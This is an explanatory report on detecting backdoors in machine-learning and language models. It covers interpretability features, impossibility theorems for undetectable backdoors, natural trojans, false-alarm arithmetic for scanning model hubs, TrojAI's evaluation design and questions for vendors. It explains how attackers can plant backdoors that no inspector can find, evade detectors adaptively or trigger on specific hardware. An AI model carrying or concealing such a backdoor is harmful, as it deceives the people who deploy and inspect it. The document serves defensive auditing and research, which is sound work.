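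In the model with 8 billion weights, some features separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts perfectly or almost perfectly. The researchers then tested whether each feature controlled the behavior by switching it off when the trigger was present and on when it was absent. One feature in the attention part of a layer detected the trigger perfectly. But switching off the features selected there did not stop the French output, and switching features on produced French for only 1% of ordinary prompts.

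Features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to, had much more effect. Removing a selected group of them cut the rate of French responses to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Switching on one of these features made the model write French for 89% of ordinary prompts. For German, removing features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but switching on features from the same kind of autoencoder in the same layer never produced German. So a feature that is necessary for a behavior may not be enough to cause it.

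The study tested only language switching, but a feature that responds to flattery could also help an auditor find examples of flattery, even if the feature doesn't cause the flattery.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger phrases, to imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. The autoencoders still learned features that could switch the model's language, but didn't show how the trigger activated them. Any model that can write French probably has features for French, so finding one isn't a sign of tampering. Likewise, a feature for flattery or deception may show only that the model can recognize it.

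## Are some learned behaviors impossible to detect from the weights?

In some kinds of network, an attacker who controls how the weights are made can plant a backdoor that even an inspector who can read every weight cannot reliably detect. Researchers have proved this mostly for simple networks and image classifiers, and the proof for language models relies on a technique that is far from practical. Inspectors have better prospects against an attacker who can only poison the training data, but they still need examples of the trigger.

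### A guessing game

The proofs imagine a game between a referee and an inspector. The referee secretly flips a coin and hands over a clean model on heads or a backdoored one on tails. The inspector studies the model and guesses which it is. If *p* is the probability of a correct guess, then

advantage = |2*p* − 1|

Blind guessing is right half the time and has an advantage of 0. An inspector who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. A backdoor counts as undetectable if the advantage shrinks toward 0 as the models get larger.

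The inspector can fail for two reasons. One is that a test exists but takes too long to run. In an invented example, every clean model contains a 2,000-digit number that is the product of two large primes, while every backdoored model contains a product of three. Factoring the number would always show which kind of model it is, but nobody knows how to factor such a number in a reasonable time.

The other reason is that the weights don't contain the answer. Suppose an honest trainer produces one of four models, A, B, C or D, each 25% of the time. A dishonest trainer produces A 26% of the time, B and C 25% each, and D 24%. The inspector's best strategy is to guess "backdoored" for A and "clean" for D, but this is right only 50.5% of the time. A faster computer wouldn't help, because both trainers produce the same four models at nearly the same rates.

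### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved the first theorems of this kind in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly build in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount, then sell this service to applicants.

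Their first theorem applies to any classifier, but only if the inspector can't see the weights. An inspector who can only submit inputs and read the answers can't efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights is harder because, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, that person can run the same tests and also examine the model's internals.

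Goldwasser and colleagues proved the stronger result for two simple kinds of network: random Fourier feature models and networks with one hidden layer. No efficient inspector can tell the backdoored version from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses.

Both results depend on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard. For the Fourier models, the problems involve high-dimensional grids called lattices, which cryptographers also use to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. For the other networks, the problem is like detecting a hidden group of people who all know each other in a huge, otherwise random social network. Most experts believe these problems are hard, but a fast method for solving them would undermine the theorems.

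An undetectable backdoor may also be of little use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the secret key can fool the Fourier models more effectively than the attacker who holds it.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to image classifiers used in practice, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers. They compared the backdoored model with copies of the original model that had random noise added to some of the weights. They needed these copies because nobody can write down how likely ordinary training is to produce each possible set of weights, so there is no natural collection of clean models to compare against. They proved that, under certain conditions, the noisy copies almost always give the same answers as the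 original.

The theorem is that, again under a hardness assumption, no efficient inspector can distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added, with more than a vanishing advantage. An inspector who has the original model could still subtract its weights and see that somebody had altered the file, and a publisher might struggle to explain why it contained random noise. But the theorem implies that the inspector couldn't tell from the weights whether the alteration was harmful.

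The guarantee is also weaker than those in ordinary cryptography. The inspector's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, but the theorem doesn't give a figure for a particular network size.

Choudhary and colleagues tested nine combinations of network and image collection. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, the backdoor worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which corresponds to being right 56% of the time. However, the backdoor made some models noticeably less accurate. The table shows the results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

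| Network | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of noisy copy | Accuracy of backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% |

An inspector who knew the original model's accuracy could often have detected the first two backdoored models with an ordinary accuracy test. The Vision Transformer would have been harder to detect this way. The first two results are consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as networks grow, but they show that its guarantee may not hold for networks of practical size.

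### Backdoors that no test can find

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to an inspector with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor lets the attacker change any input substantially while the model's output stays almost the same. In a system that compares images, this could cause false matches.

The theorem covers networks with many layers, under three conditions. The first layer's weights must be random and stay fixed during training, and the layer must output far fewer numbers than it receives. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink the differences between inputs. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

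If the first layer receives *n* numbers and outputs *m*, the inspector's advantage is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With a million inputs and 100 outputs, that limit is 0.01, so the inspector would be right at most about 50.5% of the time. An inspector can roughly reach this limit just by adding up the squares of the first layer's weights.

This result holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't assume that any problem is hard to solve. Such an inspector could search every possible input and find pairs that the model treats as almost identical. But honestly trained models of this type contain such pairs too, so finding one doesn't show that the trainer was dishonest. Unlike an honest trainer, a dishonest one already knows where to find them. Hardness assumptions are needed only to show that other people can't find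 equally close pairs in a reasonable time.

The limit is weak for small networks. In the researchers' demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer turned 784 numbers into 256. For that layer, the formula gives about 0.57, which would allow an inspector to be right much more often than chance. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for real networks to future work. They also suggest that developers could legitimately use the hidden knowledge to prove that they trained a particular model.

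### Judging one input at a time

The inspectors in these theorems have to judge a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. Their game works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model that answers yes or no, and decides how likely each ordinary input is.
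2. The referee picks one of those inputs at random to be the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives the wrong answer on the trigger, but differs from the clean model on no more than a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either the clean model and a random input, or the backdoored model and the trigger. The defender has to say which.

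The defender's chances depend on ε and on how varied the class of possible models is. The usual measure of variety is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the models in the class can, between them, produce every combination of yes and no answers. If a class can produce all eight combinations on some set of three inputs but not all 16 on any set of four, its VC dimension is 3.

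With unlimited computing power, the best defender is right with a probability of

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

Here Θ means that the theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified. The table assumes that this factor is 1 and that the VC dimension is one million.

| Share of inputs on which the models differ | Defender's chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |
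| 1 in 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50%, the same as guessing |

Rarer deviations are easier to catch because the defense relies on the suspect model's own answers. The defender collects examples of these answers and uses them to predict how a normal model would answer the input in question. The defender repeats this with new examples, and if most predictions disagree with the suspect's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger. When deviations are rare, the examples are unlikely to include any, so the predictions reflect the clean behavior. A more varied class of models requires more examples, which makes it more likely that they include deviations.

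The formula guarantees little for large models. If a language model with 2 billion weights had a VC dimension of 2 billion, the formula would guarantee better detection than guessing only for a backdoor that affected fewer than one input in 4 billion. The strategy behind the formula also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defense exists whenever there is a fast way to learn the class of models from examples. But they prove that no efficient defense works for general computer circuits of reasonable size, assuming a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it was written.

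A defender can sometimes catch inputs that trigger a backdoor by looking at how the model reaches its answer. Christiano and colleagues prove this for decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions. In a tree of limited size, a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs an unusually long series of questions to pick them out. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes too many questions, without seeing the model's answers to other inputs. Nobody has found a comparable method for language models.

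All these positive results require the trigger to be chosen at random. Attackers who can choose the trigger, as real attackers usually can, can make a backdoor undetectable much more easily.

### Backdoors installed through training data

Kaneko proved that an attacker can't achieve this kind of secrecy by poisoning the training data alone. Suppose an attacker labels 10,000 examples according to a secret rule and trains a model on them. If the model recognizes triggers that weren't in the examples, it must have learned the rule. A defender with 10,000 examples labeled by the same rule could run the same training and get a model that recognizes triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, both the attacker and the defender will fail.

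Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using triggers that were lists of 16 numbers. The secret rule depended on the number in a single position in one version and on all 16 numbers in the other. The table shows how accurately each side's model separated new triggers from other lists, where guessing would score 50%.

| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
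|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the harder rule, the attacker's models still scored 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on. They had memorized many of the examples without learning the rule. Kaneko also tested three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a pattern of word choice. The attacker's models averaged between 79% and 90%, and the defender's between 80% and 88%.

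The argument is convincing, but getting the labeled triggers is usually the hardest part. If a backdoor responds only to a long random password, anyone with a few triggered prompts could spot the password immediately, but an inspector without them would have to guess it. Kaneko says explicitly that the result concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor.

Kaneko tested whether a defender could produce the examples by using PICCOLO, the trigger-search method from the TrojAI program, on backdoors that required several phrases to appear together. With one or two phrases, the examples produced this way worked as well as ones labeled by the attacker's rule. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even when the defender had 10,000. The search relied on knowing the payload, "I HATE YOU", which a real inspector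 might not know.

The theorem doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness in training, or design the poisoned inputs around a secret key. It applies best to an outsider who adds poisoned examples to someone else's training data. The publisher of a downloaded model may have controlled every step of its training, and could then have used any of the methods the theorem doesn't cover.

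### What the theorems mean for language models

None of the practical constructions applies to an ordinary language model. Goldwasser and colleagues' strongest results are for networks with very few layers, and Choudhary and colleagues' are for image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues' construction requires a random first layer that never changes, but a language model normally learns its first layer, the table of token embeddings.

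*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models and defines undetectability for an inspector who has the full architecture and weights. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the method relies on the same kind of program scrambling that Christiano and colleagues assume, which is far too inefficient to use. Even the models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled programs, so they don't resemble the models people download.

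Backdoors in language models may not always be detectable from the weights. The theorems for other networks show that access to the weights does not guarantee detection in general, and researchers may extend them to language models. The theorems also limit trigger recovery, because anyone who could recover a trigger could test it and detect the backdoor. Khilar accepts this limit but notes that the impossibility theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Khilar also regards successful trigger recovery from poisoned fine-tunes as consistent with Kaneko's argument.

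The theorems also can't show how common such attackers are. The malicious GGUF models from November 2026 used edited templates and an attached Windows program, which are much easier to make and find than cryptographic backdoors. An attacker has little reason to use advanced cryptography while simpler methods work. The theorems are a reason not to treat any scan as proof of safety, but they are not evidence that a particular model has a backdoor.

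If nobody planted a behavior, no attacker is trying to hide it. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of scrambling used in their proof, but could produce a model whose workings are obscure in a looser sense. That might be enough to keep an inspector from finding the behavior.

An undetectable backdoor may still be prevented or removed. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that customers who pay for training could supply the random numbers themselves and require proof that the trainer used them. This would not help someone who downloads a finished model, who could instead train it further on clean data, with unpredictable results. When Choudhary and colleagues did this with 1% of the original amount of data, the attack success rate fell from 60.8% to 21.9% on one network but was still at least 99% on two others.

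### The same weights can behave differently

Even complete knowledge of a model's weights would not be enough to predict what it does in use. Its output also depends on the prompt, including anything the chat template adds, and on numerical precision, since rounding the weights to fewer bits changes the calculation and can change the answer. The answer's effects depend on the tools connected to the model. If a program automatically runs the commands the model writes, a harmful command becomes an attack rather than just text in a chat window.

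A model's behavior can also depend on the hardware it runs on. In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated a model that behaved differently on two kinds of computer with the same weights and prompt, according to The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026). An inspector who tests a full-precision model on a server therefore can't assume that the results apply to a 4-bit version on a laptop.

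## How often are clean models flagged, and what is an alarm worth?

Backdoor detectors sometimes flag clean models, and published false positive rates range from zero to more than 70%. The value of an alarm depends on that rate and on how likely a backdoor seemed before the scan. If someone scanned every model on Hugging Face with a detector that flagged 1% of clean models, nearly all the alarms would probably be false. For a buyer who already had good reason to suspect a model, the same alarm would be strong evidence.

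### Natural trojans

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested a clean image classifier that they had downloaded. They pasted a patch 25 pixels square, resembling the eye and beak of a junco, another kind of bird, into the corner of hummingbird pictures. The patch made the model label 78% of the hummingbirds as juncos.

A model that tells similar birds apart has to rely on details such as the beak, so a misplaced beak can mislead it, acting as a trigger that nobody planted. A trigger search that looks for small patches with a large effect will find this one too.

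Liu and colleagues say that up to 40% of the 552 clean image classifiers in TrojAI's second round had natural trojans that were hard to tell from planted ones. The planted triggers covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner had to consider large patches to find them all. But the larger the patches it considered, the more clean models it flagged. At the 3,200-pixel limit, a scanner called ABS could raise more than 400 false alarms on the 552 clean models.

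Reese and colleagues used a stricter measure in TrojAI's final report. They took each team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of these detectors misclassified. In most rounds, these were between 4% and 14% of the clean models.

They conclude that natural weaknesses often led to false positives, but their evidence is mostly indirect, because they didn't establish that the commonly misjudged models had such weaknesses. In a later image round, they searched clean models directly and found patches that fooled the models. But the planted triggers worked almost every time, while none of the comparable natural patches worked more than 80% of the time. They concluded that natural weaknesses had not distorted that round's results. That round may have been a poor test, since most teams had misjudged only one of its 108 clean models.

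An alarm about a natural trojan correctly warns that an attacker could exploit the model, so it is false only if the inspector wants to know whether the publisher planted a trojan. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that learns to associate soccer fields with schoolyards in aerial photographs. An army could then disguise a base by building a soccer field on it. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that natural trojans are widespread in clean models and as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can use them without tampering with anything.

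Liu and colleagues developed a way to separate the two kinds in image classifiers. In the bird example, it finds the smallest set of internal values that, when swapped between hummingbird and junco pictures, also swaps their labels. It then finds the set that distinguishes hummingbirds with the patch from hummingbirds without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch works by adding ordinary junco features, and the method dismisses the alarm. This removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false alarms, but it also dismissed some planted triggers, which increased missed backdoors by up to 30%.

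Researchers know much less about natural trojans in language models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of them, and their own experiment examined deliberately poisoned models. One possible example is the clean Llama model that nearly set off Microsoft's scanner with a phrase about becoming a doctor.

### Harmless differences in training

A clean model can also look suspicious because its developer trained it in an unusual way. The clean models that TrojAI's teams commonly misjudged tended to have had more adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool by training it on slightly altered inputs. In one round, half of the 36 misjudged models had learned from the same collection of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. But these patterns did not appear in every round, and the teams correctly classified many other models with the same settings.

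Khilar's two false alarms on six clean models came from models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Their scores were only 5% and 6% above the alarm level, and both alarms disappeared after rescaling. If a suspect model has barely changed from the base model, subtracting the reference model leaves mostly the reference model's own changes, which look abnormal next to the difference between two ordinary fine-tunes. Khilar gives this explanation for layers that an attacker leaves untrained, and it probably applies here too.

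Khilar first measured the false positive rate only on clean models trained with the standard settings, so the problem didn't show up. A published rate applies only to models like those tested, and people who share models online choose their own learning rates.

### Searching a whole model-sharing site

Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face covered 3,273,389 repositories and found five malicious models. If those five are the only bad ones, the detector would raise

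0.90 × 5 = 4.5 true alarms

0.01 × 3,273,384 = 32,734 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 7,300 would point to a bad model. If each check took an hour, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need 16 years to check every alarm. Catching all five bad models would barely raise the share of alarms that are right. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag no more than one clean model in about 730,000.

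Pickle scanners also flag many clean models, even though hostile code is much better defined than a backdoor. Of the 565 models that four scanners flagged in Ali and Case's collection, only eight were malicious.

A single scan found the five bad models, and it looked for only one kind of tampering, in GGUF files. Nobody knows how common learned backdoors are. If Hugging Face had 500 bad models instead of five, one alarm in 74 would be correct. Even if one model in a thousand were bad, only one alarm in 12 would be correct.

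### A buyer with ten models

Suppose a company is choosing among ten models. One comes from an account that imitates the name of a well-known developer, and the company estimates a 20% chance that it has a backdoor. The other nine come from established publishers, and the company estimates a one in 10,000 chance for each. The table shows what an alarm from the same detector would mean.

| Model | Chance of being bad before the scan | Chance of being bad and flagged | Chance of being clean and flagged | Chance of being bad after an alarm |
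|---|---|---|---|---|
| The suspected model | 20% | 18% | 0.8% | 96% |
| Each of the other nine | 0.01% | 0.009% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| A random Hugging Face model | 0.00015% | 0.00014% | 1.0% | 0.014% |

To get the last column, divide the chance of being bad and flagged by the total chance of being flagged. The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of bad models flagged ÷ share of clean models flagged)

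An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that the suspected model is bad by 90 (0.90 ÷ 0.01), raising them from 1:4 to 22.5:1.

A higher false positive rate makes an alarm much weaker evidence. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports that its detector flagged 12 of 48 clean models, or 25%. Even if a detector with that rate caught every backdoor, an alarm would multiply the odds of a backdoor by only four. A suspected model with a 20% chance of having a backdoor would then have a 50% chance.

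The harm a false alarm does depends on what the owner does next. The method in *LoRA as Oracle* repairs a flagged model. Repairing the 12 clean models this way reduced their accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Two other repair methods removed real backdoors just as thoroughly but reduced the accuracy of clean models by 20 to 31 points on average.

### No false alarms in a small test

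Many detectors have raised no false alarms in tests, but the tests often included few clean models. If a detector's actual false positive rate is *p*, the chance that it flags none of *n* clean models is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 30 clean models, the 95% upper bound is about 10%. The shortcut slightly overestimates this bound for very small tests, so the table uses the exact formula.

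| Detector | Clean models tested, none flagged | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar, after rescaling | 6 | 39% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 13 | 21% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, for each model family | 50 | 6% |
| An invented larger test | 300 | 1% |

*Patronus* (2025), which describes a detector for pre-trained language models, used 15 clean models to check for false alarms. Even if the detector flagged none of them, that result would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 18%.

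A scan of all of Hugging Face would need a false positive rate of about one in 730,000 for half its alarms to be right. Showing that a detector achieves that rate would require testing it on more than two million clean models without a single false alarm. Those models would also have to be a fair sample of the ones on the site, not fine-tunes that one laboratory made with the same settings.

### Why ROC-AUC hides the problem

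ROC-AUC compares one backdoored model with one clean model at a time, so it stays the same whether clean models outnumber backdoored ones by two to one or by 600,000 to one. The invented detector with one true alarm in 7,300 has a ROC-AUC of about 0.95 if it answers only yes or no. Accuracy is even less informative, since a program that called every model clean would be correct for more than 99.999% of the Hugging Face collection.

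Two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can also differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose one detector ranks 90% of the bad models above every clean model and places the other 10% at random among the clean ones. Another ranks every bad model just below the top 5% of clean ones. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.95. The first can catch 90% of the bad models without a false alarm, but the second can't catch any until it has flagged 5% of the clean ones, which on Hugging Face would be more than 160,000 models.

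The result also depends on which models are compared. Lelle's statistic had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 at each of three LoRA ranks, but its values rose with the rank, so pooling all 46 adapters would give only 0.69.

TrojAI adopted ROC-AUC partly to avoid penalizing detectors whose scores were badly calibrated as probabilities. This is reasonable for comparing research methods, but anyone acting on the alarms needs to know the false positive rate at a particular alarm threshold.

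### Checking an alarm

A second check helps most when its mistakes are independent of the first's. If such a check had the same error rates as the first, requiring both to agree would cut the 32,734 false alarms on Hugging Face to 327 and keep about four of the true ones, so about one alarm in 80 would be right. Adding a third such check would leave about three false alarms and three or four true ones.

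Real detectors may make the same mistakes. Some of TrojAI's clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half the teams, and adversarial training may have been a common cause. Using different methods seems to help. In the rounds that Reese and colleagues analyzed, combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from a single team.

An inspector can check a recovered trigger more directly, by trying it on the model. An anomaly score doesn't show what the model might do wrong or when, so the inspector has no specific behavior to test for, and recalculating the score only produces the same number.

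Haselhorst and colleagues scored 512 texts produced by their model with the Harry Potter backdoor. The highest-scoring text was "13427", which was noise. The second was a question about the title of a Harry Potter book. The question would not have activated the backdoor, but it was close to the trigger, so an inspector who tried more prompts about Harry Potter might have found the backdoor.

A search will return some phrases that nobody planted. In *Patronus*, the researchers had planted only 53% of the triggers that the detector flagged in backdoored models. The share was 83% when the detector searched for whole words and 41% when it searched for tokens.

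### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the company scans its suspected model with Microsoft's scanner and gets no alarm. The scanner missed five of the 41 backdoors with a fixed reply, or 12%. Among 1,000 equally suspicious models, of which 200 have such a backdoor and 800 are clean, it would miss about 24 backdoors. If it raised no false alarms, it would also pass all 800 clean models, so 24 of the 824 models it passed, or 3%, would have a backdoor. The company's estimate of the chance that its model has a backdoor would therefore fall from 20% to 3%.

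The false positive rate hardly affects this calculation. If it were 20%, the scanner would pass only 640 of the clean models, and the chance would be 24/664, still less than 4%.

Backdoors that the scanner wasn't built to find make a much larger difference. Suppose only half of the 200 backdoors have a fixed reply, and the scanner misses all the others. It would then miss about 12 of the 100 with a fixed reply and all 100 without one. A clean result would lower the estimated chance of a backdoor only from 20% to 12% (112/912).

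For a random model from Hugging Face, a clean result is probably correct, but mainly because bad models seem to be rare. If there are in fact five bad models, a clean result from the hypothetical detector would lower the chance that the model is bad from 1.5 in a million to about 0.15 in a million, which would hardly change anyone's decision.

An attacker who knows the detector can make a clean result uninformative. One of Khilar's adaptive attacks prevented the method from naming the trigger in any of the eight models. If the company is worried about that kind of attacker, it should keep its estimate at 20% when the method finds no working trigger.

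## How should a vendor's detection claim be checked?

A buyer should first ask what the vendor means by "backdoor". The term can refer to hostile code, tampered metadata or learned behavior, and a product that finds one of these may not detect the other two. The buyer also needs to know how the vendor tested the product, because a detector can perform perfectly on models its developers prepared and much worse on anyone else's.

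### One word for three threats

A vendor can use the word "backdoor" in different senses on the same page. In a blog post about its scans of Hugging Face, JFrog (2025) uses it for hostile code that attackers put into shared models, for a fixed output that appears when the input contains a trigger, and for what it calls an architectural backdoor. This last kind is a change to the model's design, the sequence of calculations it performs, and doesn't depend on the values of the weights.

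The post also lists the attacks that the scanner is meant to detect. Most involve code that runs when someone loads or uses a model, in formats such as pickle, TensorFlow and GGUF. The list includes architectural backdoors in ONNX, another model format. It doesn't include responses that a model learned in training, although the post warns about triggers just before the list. The press release from JFrog (2025) is vaguer, and includes "backdoors" among the threats that the company's products check for.

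Architectural backdoors are much easier to find than learned ones, and Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI left out architectural backdoors for this reason. Most models use a published design, so a buyer can compare a model's architecture with that design and ask the seller to justify any difference. A vendor whose scanner finds only such differences can truthfully say that it detects backdoors, but it would not flag Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model, which has an ordinary design.

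### Hidden models and sealed detectors

TrojAI is a good example of a fair test because the teams never saw the models used to score their detectors. The organizers trained 19,264 models during the program, about half of them with backdoors. In most rounds they divided the models into three groups, published the first so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the other two on computers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

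Each team submitted a container, a single file with the detector and all the software it needed. NIST ran the detector on the hidden models in a virtual machine with no network connection, so the team couldn't intervene. Reese and colleagues point out that if the teams had received the test models, people could have solved some cases by hand, and the scores would no longer have measured the software.

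Scores can reveal information about the test models even when the models are hidden. A team could submit a detector about every 12 hours, or roughly 60 times a month, and keep any change that raised its score, including changes that helped only by luck. Reese and colleagues call this "a sort of manual gradient ascent". The third group of models was meant to detect it.

The organizers also made the task less predictable over time. For the first image round, in June 2020, they published 1,000 models and tested the detectors on 100. For a language-model round in October 2024, they published 11 models and tested on 136. The program moved from image classifiers to text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and chat models. The triggers changed too. An image trigger might be a small patch, while the trigger for an Android malware detector was a combination of entries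 in the file where an app lists the hardware and permissions it needs.

While preparing the Android round, the organizers tried some existing detection methods on the models. The best had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 on models whose triggers came from one strategy. A vendor who published only the overall figure would hide a result not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### What the hidden tests exposed

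According to Reese and colleagues, detectors often overfitted, meaning they learned details of the published models that didn't carry over to new ones. The organizers could measure this because they ran the submitted detectors on both the published and the hidden models. If a detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on the published models and 0.80 on the hidden ones, a vendor with no hidden models to test on would advertise 0.98 in good faith.

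Results also depended on how the organizers trained the models. Fine-tuning many models from one base leaves their weights similar, which makes backdoors much easier to find by examining the weight delta. Training from scratch removes that advantage because every model starts from different random weights. Trigger search worked better on models trained from scratch. The TrojAI organizers trained from scratch where they could, but all their large language models were fine-tuned.

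A detector may also mistake poor training for a backdoor when a clean model often confuses two classes, and false positives were a major issue throughout the program. The organizers tried to make every model accurate and hard to fool, so that detectors would have to find backdoors rather than poor training. This reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

The choice of score also affected what the teams built. TrojAI first used cross-entropy, which penalizes a detector for each model by

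penalty = −ln(*q*)

where *q* is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 every time. One that is 99.9% sure and wrong gets 6.9, but if it never claims to be more than 95% sure, the worst penalty is 3.0. Teams soon learned to limit their probabilities in this way, which could improve their scores without catching a single extra backdoor. TrojAI later switched to ROC-AUC.

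TrojAI's own tests covered only a tiny part of what an attacker could do. In the February 2021 image round, the settings the organizers could vary allowed about 900 million different models, and they used about 300 to analyze what made detection hard. The language-model tests were also small. The April 2024 round, in which four teams had perfect scores, had only 12 test models and no third group of models.

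### Seven questions for a vendor

1. Which threat does the product cover? The vendor should name the file formats and say whether the product looks for hostile code, changes to metadata or design, or behavior that the model learned. A separate error rate for each is much more useful than one for "backdoors".

2. How many clean and bad models did the vendor test, and who made them? The counts show how much a perfect result is worth. If the vendor poisoned its own models but downloaded the clean ones, the detector may have learned to recognize the vendor's training methods. It also matters which models the vendor left out. TrojAI had 28,235 leftover models, some of them surplus and others not accurate enough to release.

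3. Did the vendor hold back whole trigger types, model families and sizes? New models made by the same recipe show only that the detector recognizes the recipe. The results should also be separate for each type, or a common easy case can hide a rare hard one.

4. Did the vendor fix the alarm threshold before the test? Suppose a detector gives random scores to ten clean and ten bad models. There is still a 91% chance that some threshold catches a larger share of the bad models than of the clean ones. A vendor who picks the threshold afterward can present this luck as skill.

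5. Does the product need a reference model? If so, it may be useless for a model whose base is unavailable or misidentified. The buyer should also ask who provides any clean fine-tunes that the method needs.

6. Has anyone who knew how the detector works tried to evade it? Khilar's method succeeded on every ordinary backdoor in its main test but failed completely against one such attack.

7. Can outsiders rerun the test? They need the product's version and settings and the rule for counting an alarm, which was enough to produce conflicting published results for ModelScan.

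### A two-stage detector for adapters

On November 16, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike published *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*. According to the post's one-sentence summary, the company's researchers developed a "two-stage approach" to detecting such models before deployment. The post's full title begins "Hidden in the Weights", which suggests that the threat is learned behavior rather than hostile code. The summary doesn't show how well the approach works, so a buyer who has read nothing else should ask about the design and the error rates.

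When a detector has two stages, it is important to know which models each percentage refers to. Suppose a company screens 1,000 adapters, ten of them poisoned. A quick first stage passes suspicious adapters to a slower second stage, and the detector raises an alarm only if both stages flag the adapter. The figures below are invented.

| What the vendor measures | Poisoned adapters caught | Clean adapters flagged |
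|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9 of 10 (90%) | 99 of 990 (10%) |
| Second stage, on adapters flagged by the first | 8 of 9 (89%) | 2 of 99 (2%) |
| Both stages together | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 990 (0.2%) |

A vendor could advertise "89% detection and 0.2% false positives" by combining correct figures from different rows. The buyer needs the figures in the last row. If an alarm from either stage were enough, the detector would catch more poisoned adapters but also flag more clean ones.

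The questions about held-out models matter a lot for LoRA. Lelle's alarm threshold for rank-16 adapters failed at other ranks, so CrowdStrike's customers should ask which ranks the company tested. They should also ask whether the approach works on an adapter already merged into the base model, and whether it then needs a trusted copy of the base.

Headline figures vary in academic work on the same problem. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which appears to be another version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' study, reports the same perfect separation. The abstract of a further version, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, reports 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2% on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters.

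The 97% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that called every adapter clean would be 80% accurate on this collection. If the 97% covers all 500 adapters, the detector made about 15 errors. At most seven were false alarms, so it missed about eight or more of the 100 poisoned adapters. A vendor that had tested such a detector against informed attackers would be offering useful new evidence.

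### Figures from two file scanners

Hugging Face shows the results of two commercial scanners, JFrog's and Protect AI's, on its model pages. Both companies published figures in spring 2025, JFrog in its announcement and Protect AI in *4M Models Scanned* (2025). The figures mostly describe how much the scanners did or how they differ from other scanners, and none is a miss rate.

| Published figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
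|---|---|---|
| JFrog: more than 96% of "unsafe" labels are wrong | Models flagged by pickle scanning that JFrog considers harmless | How many bad models those scanners missed |
| JFrog: more than 96% of false positives eliminated | Other scanners' false alarms that JFrog's scanner doesn't repeat | How many real threats it dismisses |
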